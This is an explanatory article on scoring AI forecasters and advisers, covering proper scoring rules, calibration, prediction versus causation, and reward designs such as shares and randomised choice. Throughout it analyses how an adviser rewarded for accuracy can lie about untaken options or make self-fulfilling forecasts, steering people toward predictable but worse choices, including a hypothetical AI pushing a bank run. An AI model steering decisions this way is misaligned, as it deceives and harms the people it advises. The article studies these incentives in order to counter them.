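# Accurate forecasts that make bad advice in AI decision support

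## What is the difference between a good forecast and good advice?

A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is to happen, and advice is a recommendation about what to do. People mostly want forecasts to help them decide what to do. A doctor estimates a patient's risk to decide on a treatment, and a city estimates which restaurants are likely to fail a hygiene check to decide where to send its inspectors. AI systems now do a good deal of this work, sometimes by giving only a probability and sometimes by recommending an option. Such systems are called decision support. The adviser is the person or AI system that supplies the forecast or recommendation, and the decision maker is the person or body that chooses the action and bears its result.

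AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters. By July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, on ForecastBench, a running test maintained by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus matched ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

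A system that forecasts accurately does not necessarily give good advice. In weather forecasting, Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) separates consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster thinks) from quality (it matches what then happens) and value (it helps somebody decide better). The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and hardly any value. It also describes a model that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Such a model scores badly on most standard measures, yet it may be very useful to someone who has to issue a public forecast.

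### From probabilities to an action

An action is something the decision maker can do, and an outcome is what happens afterwards. Utility is a number for how good the result is for the decision maker, taking into account the cost or inconvenience of the action. For example, suppose someone is leaving for work and there is a 30% chance of rain. The utilities below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

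| Action | Chance of rain | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 30% | 80 | 90 | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 87 |
| Leave it at home | 30% | 0 | 100 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70 |

An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Here that means taking the umbrella, even though the day will probably stay dry. With these utilities, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in nine, or about 11%.

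The right advice also depends on how much the walker minds getting wet. Someone who hardly minds might give getting wet a utility of 80 instead of 0. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 94, and the same 30% forecast supports the opposite advice.

### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Let q be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (q − y)². The log score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both are losses, so lower is better. Some authors reverse the sign and call the scores rewards, which does not change how forecasts rank.

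A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not; the log scores are 0.36 and 1.20. The two scores differ most when a forecaster gives an event no chance and it happens. The Brier score is then 1, its maximum, and the log score is infinite.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting their true belief. The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p and considers stating q. The expected loss is

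p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the stated probability q, which appears only in the squared gap between q and the believed probability p. That gap is zero when q = p. For the log score, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this point is the minimum. Under both scores, stating any probability other than p raises the expected loss.

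Many reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) use the absolute error, |y − q|, as a counterexample, because a forecaster who believes the chance is above one half gets the best expected score by stating 100%. Counting correct yes/no calls is no better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, which Alice forecasts at 60% and Bob at 100%. Both forecasts count as a "yes" and are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better).

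The proof assumes that p stays fixed as q varies. This is a safe assumption in weather forecasting, because the forecast does not affect the weather. But if someone acts on a forecast and the action changes the outcome, p depends on q and the proof no longer holds.

### Some events earn better scores than others

For an honest forecaster the squared gap vanishes and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p). No amount of skill removes this remainder without new information about the event. It is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. The log score behaves in the same way, with expected losses of 0.69, 0.33 and 0.06. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the expected score of an honest forecast its entropy. (Some versions of the Brier score add up the squared errors for "yes"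 and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

A mediocre forecaster of easy events will get a better score than a perfect forecaster of hard ones. Someone who says 80% about events that happen 95% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.07, where lower is better, while a perfect forecaster of coin flips cannot get below 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Yang and colleagues point out that even a single event can change in difficulty, since it may be hard to predict a week ahead and nearly certain hours before.

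The usual way to compare forecasters fairly when they faced different questions is to adjust their scores for difficulty. Meteorologists compare a forecaster with a reference such as the long-run average for the date and place, and ForecastBench, according to Epoch AI, uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. These adjustments were not designed for a forecaster whose statements influence which events happen.

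### Calibration and discrimination

An average score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it snows on 90% of the days for which they gave a 90% chance of snow. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank cases in which the event happens above cases in which it does not. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

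A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and their average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A better forecaster sorts the days into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of rain and one with a 50% chance, and forecasts those probabilities. That forecaster averages 0.17, and the improvement of 0.04 comes from discrimination. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general form, in which the expected score is miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the events themselves.

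If the better forecaster halves every probability and states 5% and 25%, the ranking of the days stays the same, so the AUC does not change, but the Brier score worsens to about 0.20. Glahn (2004) called this insensitivity to calibration a major deficiency of the ROC, the curve whose area the AUC measures. Calibration matters for advice because calculating expected utility requires the probability itself. Someone who should act whenever the risk exceeds 40% would act on the 50% days if told the true risk, but will not act if told 25%.

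But how much a forecast error matters depends on whether it changes the decision. The commuter from the earlier example takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 11%. If the true chance is 30% and the forecast is 60%, the error adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score but doesn't affect the commuter, who takes the umbrella either way. If the true chance is 15% and the forecast is 5%, the error adds only 0.01, but the commuter leaves the umbrella at home and loses 3.5 points of expected utility. Murphy reported the same pattern in weather forecasting. He found that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that an improvement on a single measure of quality need not improve value.

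### Umbrellas and rain dances

So far the action has not affected the outcome. The table gave the same 30% chance of rain in both rows because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares this case with that of a policymaker who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Both people could use a study of rain, but the commuter needs to know whether it will rain, while the policymaker needs to know whether dancing makes it rain.

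They express the contrast in a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which plays the part of utility. The effect on the payoff of changing the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the action with the outcome held fixed. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y, because the effect can depend on the outcome, as with an umbrella that is useful in rain and a burden in sunshine. The product on the right is the effect that runs through the outcome. Calculating it requires causal knowledge, because ∂Y/∂X₀ measures how much the action changes the outcome. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and prediction is enough. A rain dance has no direct effect, since rain is worth the same whether or not anybody danced, so the value of dancing depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

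An accurate forecast of a 30% chance of rain therefore doesn't help the policymaker. If there is a 50% chance that the dance goes ahead, the forecast is consistent with a 40% chance of rain after a dance and 20% without one. It is also consistent with 30% in both cases, which would make the dance a waste of money. The policymaker needs a conditional forecast, which is a set of forecasts, one for each possible action.

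"What will happen" and "what will happen if we do A" are separate questions, but past data can make them hard to tell apart. Rain is more common on days when many people carry umbrellas, so a model could use umbrellas to forecast rain very well. A reader who mistook its output for a forecast of what happens if we hand out umbrellas would conclude that doing so makes rain more likely. *Everything Is Prediction* states the general rule that the probability of an outcome given that we observe something differs from its probability given that we bring that thing about. Accurately predicting the first doesn't give us the second without further assumptions or a suitable study design, such as a randomised trial. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* observes that the causal question is still a kind of prediction, but of what would happen under a supposition. Such a prediction is also harder to check, because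 once the decision maker has acted, only the forecast for the chosen action can be compared with an outcome.

AI forecasters have built their strong record mostly on questions about what will happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking how a win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. He puts conditional forecasts first on a list of things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do.

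Even a full set of conditional forecasts doesn't determine which action is best. Choosing an action also requires utilities and a decision rule, the fixed way the decision maker turns forecasts into an action. The main example in Kleinberg and colleagues shows how many assumptions this step can hide. Hip and knee replacements take months to recover from, so they do little good to patients who die soon afterwards. Using the insurance claims of older Americans, the researchers predicted who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients did, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The researchers proposed giving the operations of these high-risk patients to other people.

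The researchers treat joint replacement as an umbrella problem, and they left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. But their proposal also assumes that the riskiest patients do not gain more from a new joint while they live. They checked this only indirectly, through records such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, which did not vary significantly with risk. These records give the assumption reasonable support, which a forecast of death could not have provided. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* raises a related objection, that the clean division between prediction and causation does not explicitly include the step of turning a prediction into an intervention.

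An accurate forecaster can give bad advice for three reasons. First, near-certain events earn better scores than coin flips, so an adviser rewarded for accuracy can gain by shaping its forecasts or recommendations to steer the decision maker toward an option whose result is easy to predict. Second, the forecast may answer the wrong question. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) explains that doctors who offer treatment to high-risk patients assume a risk model gives the risk without treatment, yet some of the patients in the model's data began treatment after the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines how acting on a medical forecast can help make it come true. Third, the step from forecast to action may be faulty. The right probability may be combined with the wrong threshold or someone else's utilities,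 or the decision maker may ignore it.

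## Why does a reward for accuracy favour options that are easy to predict?

Forecasts of near-certain events earn better scores than forecasts of coin flips, and an adviser can often influence which event its score depends on. The decision maker uses the adviser's forecasts to choose an action, and only the forecast for that action can be checked later.

### A worked example with two options

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a company that asks an adviser how likely each of several marketing campaigns is to reach a sales goal. Suppose there are two campaigns, A with a 50% chance of reaching the goal and B with a 25% chance. The company will run the campaign with the better forecast and then score the adviser on that forecast alone. The adviser knows the true chances and the company's decision rule, and wants only a good score.

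The probabilities come from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010). *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) works through the example with the log score, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works through it with the Brier score. The two later papers write scores as rewards, so higher scores (closer to zero) are better in this table.

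| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Campaign chosen | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.56 | −0.19 |

The adviser scores better under both rules by claiming that A has only a 20% chance. The company then runs B, which halves its chance of reaching the goal.

The false forecast doesn't lower the adviser's score because nobody finds out how A would have done. The forecast for B is true, so if the company kept records of many such decisions, it would find the adviser perfectly calibrated. Exaggerating B's chances would not improve the adviser's score in this example. To beat an honest 50% for A, the adviser would have to put B above 50%, and the company would then test that claim. The adviser's expected Brier score would be slightly below −0.25, which is worse than it would get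 by being honest.

Boeken and colleagues give a similar example about traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely warn of a terrible jam there. Drivers then switch to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict, and the forecaster earns a good score for Route B without being penalised for the false warning.

### Why changing the scoring rule is not enough

Othman and Sandholm proved that a large class of accuracy measures cannot solve the problem. In Hudson's restatement, no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

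A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so that swapping the labels "success" and "failure" in both the forecast and the result leaves the score unchanged. The Brier and log scores are both symmetric. A rule is quasi-strictly proper if honesty earns the highest expected score and any false forecast for the chosen action earns a strictly lower one. This definition already makes a concession, since it allows false forecasts about untaken actions as long as the adviser gains nothing from them. (Chen and Kash adjusted Othman and Sandholm's original definition, which went wrong when two options were tied.)

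For yes/no outcomes, a symmetric scoring rule can reward an adviser for steering the decision maker towards a less promising option. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a graph of the expected reward for an honest forecast against the true probability of success bends upwards everywhere. If the rule is also symmetric, the curve has the same height at 25% as at 75%, so its lowest point is at 50%. To give the adviser no reason to mislead, the curve must never fall as the probability of success rises, so that the adviser never loses when the decision maker takes the more promising option. A symmetric rule fails this condition because its curve falls between 0% and 50%.

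The result assumes a single adviser who cares only about the expected score, and a decision maker who always follows the best forecast and sees only the result of the chosen action. Repairs to the reward drop one or more of these assumptions or give up symmetry. Hudson points out that giving up symmetry has a drawback, because a symmetric rule works without anyone having to say how good each outcome is. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still treats the 2010 result as the limit on what ordinary scoring can do under the same assumptions about the decision maker.

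Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that covers other ways of turning forecasts into actions. If the scoring rule has to work for every possible decision rule, the usual proper scores cannot guarantee an honest forecast even for the chosen action. For example, suppose a foundation funds a long shot if its forecast chance of success is at least 10%, and otherwise funds a project with a 50% chance. The long shot's true chance is 5%. An honest adviser sends the money to the 50% project and has an expected Brier score of −0.25. An adviser who states 10% for the long shot gets it funded and has a higher expected score, −0.05, despite lying about the option that the foundation funds.

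### Bad advice with an honest forecast

An adviser who recommends a single action can steer without stating any false probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends one action and forecasts only what will happen if the decision maker takes it. The decision maker follows the recommendation and then scores the forecast. They consider what happens if the decision maker uses a version of the Brier score, written as a reward:

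score = 2 × (probability given to the actual outcome) − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities).

Suppose there are m possible outcomes, and the best action makes them all equally likely, so each has probability 1/m. An honest forecast for this action scores 2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m. Another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, and an honest forecast for it scores 2 − 1 = 1. If m is greater than 1, the expert scores higher by recommending the action that leads to the bad outcome.

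Suppose a firm has ten possible results for the year, the worst of which is bankruptcy. The best strategy makes all ten equally likely and earns the expert an expected score of 0.1. A strategy that is sure to bankrupt the firm earns the expert a score of 1. An expert who recommends this second strategy can truthfully forecast bankruptcy with 100% confidence, and makes a false statement only in saying that the firm should adopt it.

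Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this problem also arises with rewards other than the Brier score. If a reward gives the expert an incentive to recommend the best action, it can strictly encourage honest reporting only of the expected utility of that action's results. Any extra reward for accuracy about other details would favour recommending actions with predictable results.

### When the incentive does harm

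The incentive to steer doesn't always lead to a worse choice. It is easiest to see when it does by going back to Brier losses, where lower is better. Let p be the best option's probability of success and q a worse option's, so that q is less than p. With an honest forecast for the chosen option, the adviser's expected loss is p(1 − p) if the decision maker takes the best option and q(1 − q) if the decision maker takes the worse one. The worse option gives the adviser a better score when q(1 − q) is below p(1 − p). The difference between the two losses is

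p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q).

Since p is greater than q, the first bracket is positive. The adviser therefore prefers the worse option exactly when the second bracket is also positive, that is, when q is less than 1 − p.

If p is at most one half, every worse option meets this condition. If p is above one half, only options with q below 1 − p do. The same condition applies to the log score, because under both scores the expected loss of an honest forecast depends only on how far the probability is from one half.

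| Success chance of the best option | Expected Brier loss | Worse options that earn the adviser a better score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | all of them |
| 50% | 0.25 | all of them |
| 70% | 0.21 | those below 30% |
| 90% | 0.09 | those below 10% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | those below 1% |

The harm is therefore most widespread when even the best option will probably fail. Suppose a research funder is choosing between projects with a 20%, a 10% and a 1% chance of success. The adviser's expected losses are 0.16, 0.09 and about 0.01, so its order of preference is the reverse of the funder's. If every option has a better than even chance of success, the two orders agree. For example, if two operations have survival rates of 98% and 95%, the better operation for the patient also gives the adviser the better score.

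Suppose the best treatment for a patient gives a 70% chance of recovery and another gives 5%. The expected Brier losses are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. An adviser who cares only about accuracy therefore wants the patient to have the second treatment, even though 65 fewer patients in every hundred would recover. The adviser would not prefer every worse treatment, however. One with a 40% chance of recovery has an expected loss of 0.24, so the adviser would prefer the 70% treatment to it.

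The need for a believable lie limits this danger in practice. If the adviser forecasts the 5% treatment honestly, it can get that treatment chosen only by claiming that a treatment which cures 70% of patients cures fewer than 5%. A doctor who has used the better treatment would not believe this. The formal model leaves out such knowledge because its decision maker relies only on the adviser's forecasts. Smaller lies are easier to believe, but they lower the adviser's expected loss by less. Steering a decision maker from a 50% option to a 45% option lowers it by only 0.0025. The incentive is most worrying when the options differ greatly and the decision maker cannot independently tell them apart.

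### Predictable does not mean safe

Steering people towards predictable options can look like caution, even when it makes them miss a better opportunity. Suppose someone with money to spare is choosing between a savings account, whose value in a year is known, and a business venture with four equally likely results. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the Brier score, an honest forecast scores 1 for the savings account and 1/4 for the venture. An adviser rewarded by this score will recommend the savings account even if the venture is a much better choice for this investor.

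But the same adviser would also earn a score of 1 by recommending an investment that is certain to lose everything. Hudson describes the adviser as steering towards the action with lower variance, and gives the extreme example that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is as small for a treatment that works 5% of the time as for one that works 95% of the time. Low variance therefore doesn't suggest low risk here, as it usually does in finance.

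The bias can produce timid or disastrous advice, depending on which predictable options are available. A reward for accuracy gives the adviser a reason to recommend the most predictable option, even when that option is a failure. The reward does no harm when an almost certain success is available.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A similar incentive arises when the adviser gives a single forecast instead of one for each option. People react to forecasts of inflation or crime, and their reactions can change the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what a proper scoring rule encourages when forecasts can affect outcomes in this way.

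Let x be the stated probability, and let f(x) be the true probability once the forecaster has announced x. The forecast is honest if f(x) = x, so that it is still right after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a point a fixed point. The expected Brier loss is

(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)).

The second term is fixed for an ordinary forecast, but here the forecaster can lower it by pushing the true probability towards 0% or 100%. A small misstatement of an honest forecast raises the first term in proportion to the square of the misstatement, but changes the second in proportion to the misstatement itself. A small enough misstatement in the right direction therefore lowers the sum of the two terms, unless the true probability is exactly one half or a small change in the forecast has no effect on it.

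For example, suppose the true chance of an event is 35% plus half of whatever the forecaster states. The honest forecast is 70%, with an expected loss of 0.21. If the forecaster states 100%, the true chance rises to 85% and the expected loss falls to 0.15. The forecaster therefore gets a better score by stating 100%, which is 15 percentage points too high, than by stating 70%, which is exactly right.

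For every strictly proper scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which exactly one forecast is honest and the forecaster scores better with a different one. They also show that such cases are typical. If the function f is drawn at random in a suitably smooth way, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

The possible error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Let L be the most that the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. For yes/no events, their bounds imply that the forecast with the best expected Brier score is wrong by at most L/2, and the one with the best expected log score by at most about 0.22L. If L is 0.2, the error is at most 10 percentage points for the Brier score and about 4.5 for the log score. In their simulations with linear functions,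 the worst cases reached these bounds for values of L up to 0.5.

For yes/no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes, provided that L has a known limit. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that the stakes in such a rule must vary enormously between probabilities, for example by paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. These toy cases show that large errors are possible, but not how common they would be in real forecasting.

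The paper's bank run example shows that honesty alone is not enough either. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because publishing any of them makes the actual chance of a run match the forecast. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast, so a reward for accuracy favours the first two equally and gives the AI no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

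If the AI is willing to be dishonest, the formula gives a worse result. Announcing that a run is certain raises its true chance to about 95% and lowers the expected loss to 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. The log score doesn't help much, because the best report under it is about 97%, which leads to a run about 94% of the time.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a forecast can become more accurate because people react to it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game against what they believed was an AI predictor. Each player could take one box or both, and one of the boxes held money only if the AI had predicted that the player would take only that box. The "AI" in fact made the same prediction every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds.

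The increase came from the players for whom the AI always predicted two boxes. More of them took two boxes as the game went on. This may be ordinary learning, since one box earned these players nothing in a round and two boxes earned them a dollar. When the AI always predicted one box, players did not become more likely to take one box. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor can look better without becoming better, but it is weak evidence that people generally do what an AI predicts.

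This incentive is a common concern in discussions of "oracle" AI, systems that only answer questions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to give answers that make the world more predictable. Whether a real model would act on that incentive depends on its training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) attributes the pressure to steer the world to training on outcomes observed after deployment.

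Conditional forecasts are one way to deal with forecasts that change their own outcome. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that introduces social distancing if it expects many Covid-19 cases and does nothing if it expects few. In a simplified version where distancing always works, a forecast of many cases prevents them and a forecast of few cases allows them to happen, so neither forecast can be right. A conditional forecast of few cases with distancing and many without can be right. But if the government uses conditional forecasts to choose a policy, and scores the adviser only on the forecast for that policy, the adviser has the same incentive as in the example of the two marketing campaigns to favour the option that is easier to predict.

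## How can an adviser be rewarded so that honest advice pays?

An adviser rewarded only for accuracy prefers a treatment that cures 5% of patients to one that cures 70%, because the outcome of the worse treatment is easier to predict. Researchers have proposed several rewards that remove this preference. The examples below use these two treatments and assign a utility of 1 to a cure and 0 to any other outcome, so a treatment's expected utility equals its cure rate.

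### A share in the result

The simplest solution is to pay the adviser a fixed share of the decision maker's gain. An adviser who receives $100 for each recovery expects $70 from the better treatment and $5 from the worse one, and so recommends the better one. But the payment doesn't depend on the forecast, so the adviser has no reason to state the chance of recovery correctly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe rewards that encourage both a good recommendation and an honest forecast. The adviser recommends an action and reports m, the expected utility of taking it. The decision maker follows the recommendation, observes the utility y that results, and pays

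reward = m × y − m²/2.

If the true expected utility is μ, the adviser's expected reward is

mμ − m²/2 = μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

The last term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when m = μ. An honest adviser therefore expects a reward of half the squared mean, μ²/2, which is larger for better treatments.

| Treatment recommended | Reported chance of recovery | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
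| 70% treatment | 70% (true) | 0.245 |
| 5% treatment | 5% (true) | 0.00125 |
| 5% treatment | 70% (false) | −0.21 |

The same reward can be described as selling shares to the adviser. Each share pays y, and the price of the next share rises with the number already bought. The adviser buys until the price reaches what it expects a share to pay. An adviser who expects a 70% chance of recovery buys 0.7 of a share, which costs 0.245 and pays 0.49 on average. The amount it buys reveals its forecast, and owning part of the result gives it a reason to recommend the best action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every reward with the right incentives amounts to giving or selling shares in this way, with the same prices whichever action the adviser recommends.

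For a yes/no outcome, doubling the reward gives y − (y − m)², which is one point for a recovery minus the Brier loss. The adviser is still scored on accuracy, but it no longer gains by steering a patient to the 5% treatment. Doing so lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.1625 but lowers the chance of earning the recovery point by 0.65.

The main limitation is that such rewards can strictly encourage honesty only about the expected utility, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem shows. Suppose partial recovery is also possible and has a utility of 0.5, and one treatment always produces it. An adviser who recommends it can falsely forecast equal chances of full recovery, partial recovery and none. The adviser loses nothing, because the false forecast also gives an expected utility of 0.5. A doctor who wants to know the risk of no recovery therefore cannot rely on the forecast.

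The formula also assumes that expected utilities are positive. Suppose a hospital instead gives recovery a utility of 0 and failure a utility of −1. The same treatment is still better, but the expected utilities are now −0.3 and −0.95, and half their squares are 0.045 and 0.45. The adviser would earn ten times as much by recommending the worse treatment. It would in effect hold a negative number of shares and profit from failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that no adviser may be allowed to do this, so a firm that pays for advice in shares cannot let its advisers bet against it.

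Advisers paid in shares also earn money when they contribute nothing. If the doctor was going to use the 70% treatment anyway, an adviser who agrees still expects to earn 0.245. A prediction market, in which traders bet on an event, avoids this by paying traders for how far they move the forecast towards the truth. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no reward of the kind they describe can do the same. The decision maker can only adjust the size of the payment beforehand, based on how useful the adviser's information is likely to be.

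Finally, someone has to assign a numerical utility to the outcome. The formula uses only the utility of the outcome that occurs, so the decision maker doesn't have to list one for every possible outcome in advance. Assigning a utility is easy for a firm's profits but hard for a patient's quality of life. Hudson adds that the outcome may change what the decision maker wants or their ability to report it. For example, a patient left confused by a treatment may be unable to say how well it went.

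### A share plus a small bonus for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues combine a share in the result with an ordinary accuracy score. The adviser forecasts the result of every action, and the decision maker takes the action that these forecasts make look best. The adviser receives

reward = utility obtained + Δ × accuracy score,

where the utility and the accuracy score both lie between 0 and 1. The number Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions.

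Without the bonus, an adviser who forecasts 99% for the better treatment earns as much as one who forecasts 70%, because the doctor uses the same treatment either way. The bonus rewards the more accurate forecast. It never exceeds Δ, so it cannot make up for the utility lost by steering the doctor to another treatment.

Suppose the hospital knows that the two treatments differ by more than 50 percentage points, and sets Δ at 0.5. Let the accuracy score be 1 minus the Brier loss.

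| Forecast for the treatment used | Expected utility | Expected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% treatment, forecast at 70% | 0.70 | 0.395 | 1.095 |
| 70% treatment, forecast at 99% | 0.70 | 0.353 | 1.053 |
| 5% treatment, forecast at 5% | 0.05 | 0.476 | 0.526 |

This result is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, even though the bonus can reward accuracy about every detail of the outcome. The theorem covers rewards that must work whatever the adviser believes, including when two actions are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues exclude those cases by assuming a known minimum gap. The bonus must shrink towards zero as that gap does.

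With yes/no recoveries and the Brier score, the gap isn't needed, because setting Δ to 1 gives the share formula, doubled and with a constant added. The gap matters when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose one treatment has equal chances of full recovery and no recovery, for an expected utility of 0.5, and another always produces a partial recovery with a utility of 0.45. If the hospital wrongly believes that the gap exceeds 0.5 and sets Δ at 0.5, the adviser expects 0.875 from the better treatment and 0.95 from the worse but more predictable one. (These figures use half the summed squared errors, so that the loss stays between 0 and 1.) With Δ at 0.04, below the true gap of 0.05, the adviser expects more from the better treatment.

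Boeken and colleagues suggest that a minimum gap between the options is plausible for high-risk, high-reward choices, such as whether to perform a risky operation. Even then, the decision maker has to know that the options differ greatly without knowing which is better. When the options are close, the bonus is too small to give the adviser much reason to be accurate.

### Choosing at random some of the time

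Steering works because nobody tests the forecasts for untaken actions. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), the decision maker gives every action some chance of being taken. They then score the forecast for the action taken with an ordinary proper scoring rule and divide the score by the probability that action had of being taken.

Suppose a hospital uses the treatment with the better forecast for 90% of patients, chosen at random, and the other treatment for 10%. With honest forecasts, the adviser's expected loss is

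0.9 × (0.21/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475/0.1) = 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser is in effect scored on both treatments every time, and changing the hospital's choice no longer helps the adviser. If the adviser falsely gives the 70% treatment a 4% chance, the hospital uses the 5% treatment for 90% of patients, but the adviser's expected loss rises by the squared error of the lie, 0.66², to 0.693.

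Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing each grade by that chance.

A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for every action must give each one a positive probability of being taken. If two advisers disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given set of forecasts has the same expected score for both advisers. No scoring rule can then make each adviser strictly prefer to report their own true forecasts.

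Unlike shares, this method produces honest forecasts for every option and doesn't require anyone to assign a utility to the outcome to calculate the score. But the decision maker must sometimes take bad actions. In the example, 63.5 of every hundred patients recover instead of 70. A doctor who believed the forecasts could hardly justify giving one patient in ten the worse treatment.

Using the worse treatment for only 1% of patients reduces the number of lost recoveries to 0.65 per hundred patients, but it multiplies the score for that treatment by 100. If the adviser honestly forecasts a 5% chance of recovery and one of those patients recovers, the adviser's loss is about 90. The average is still correct, but it depends on rare, very large scores. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that standard scoring rules assume an adviser who cares only about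 the average reward, and that one who dislikes risk may misreport. Hudson notes that, for AI systems, the amount of training data required grows without limit as the probabilities shrink. The decision maker must also know the probabilities exactly, which is difficult for a person who only intends to "try the other option now and then".

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes a way to avoid the random choice when the decision maker has a private signal about one of the actions. The advisers forecast what the signal would show for each action, and the decision maker scores them against the signal instead of the final outcome, so their reward doesn't depend on the decision. A hospital could do this if it had an unpublished test result for one treatment, but many decision makers ask for advice because they have no such information.

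### Scoring advisers against each other

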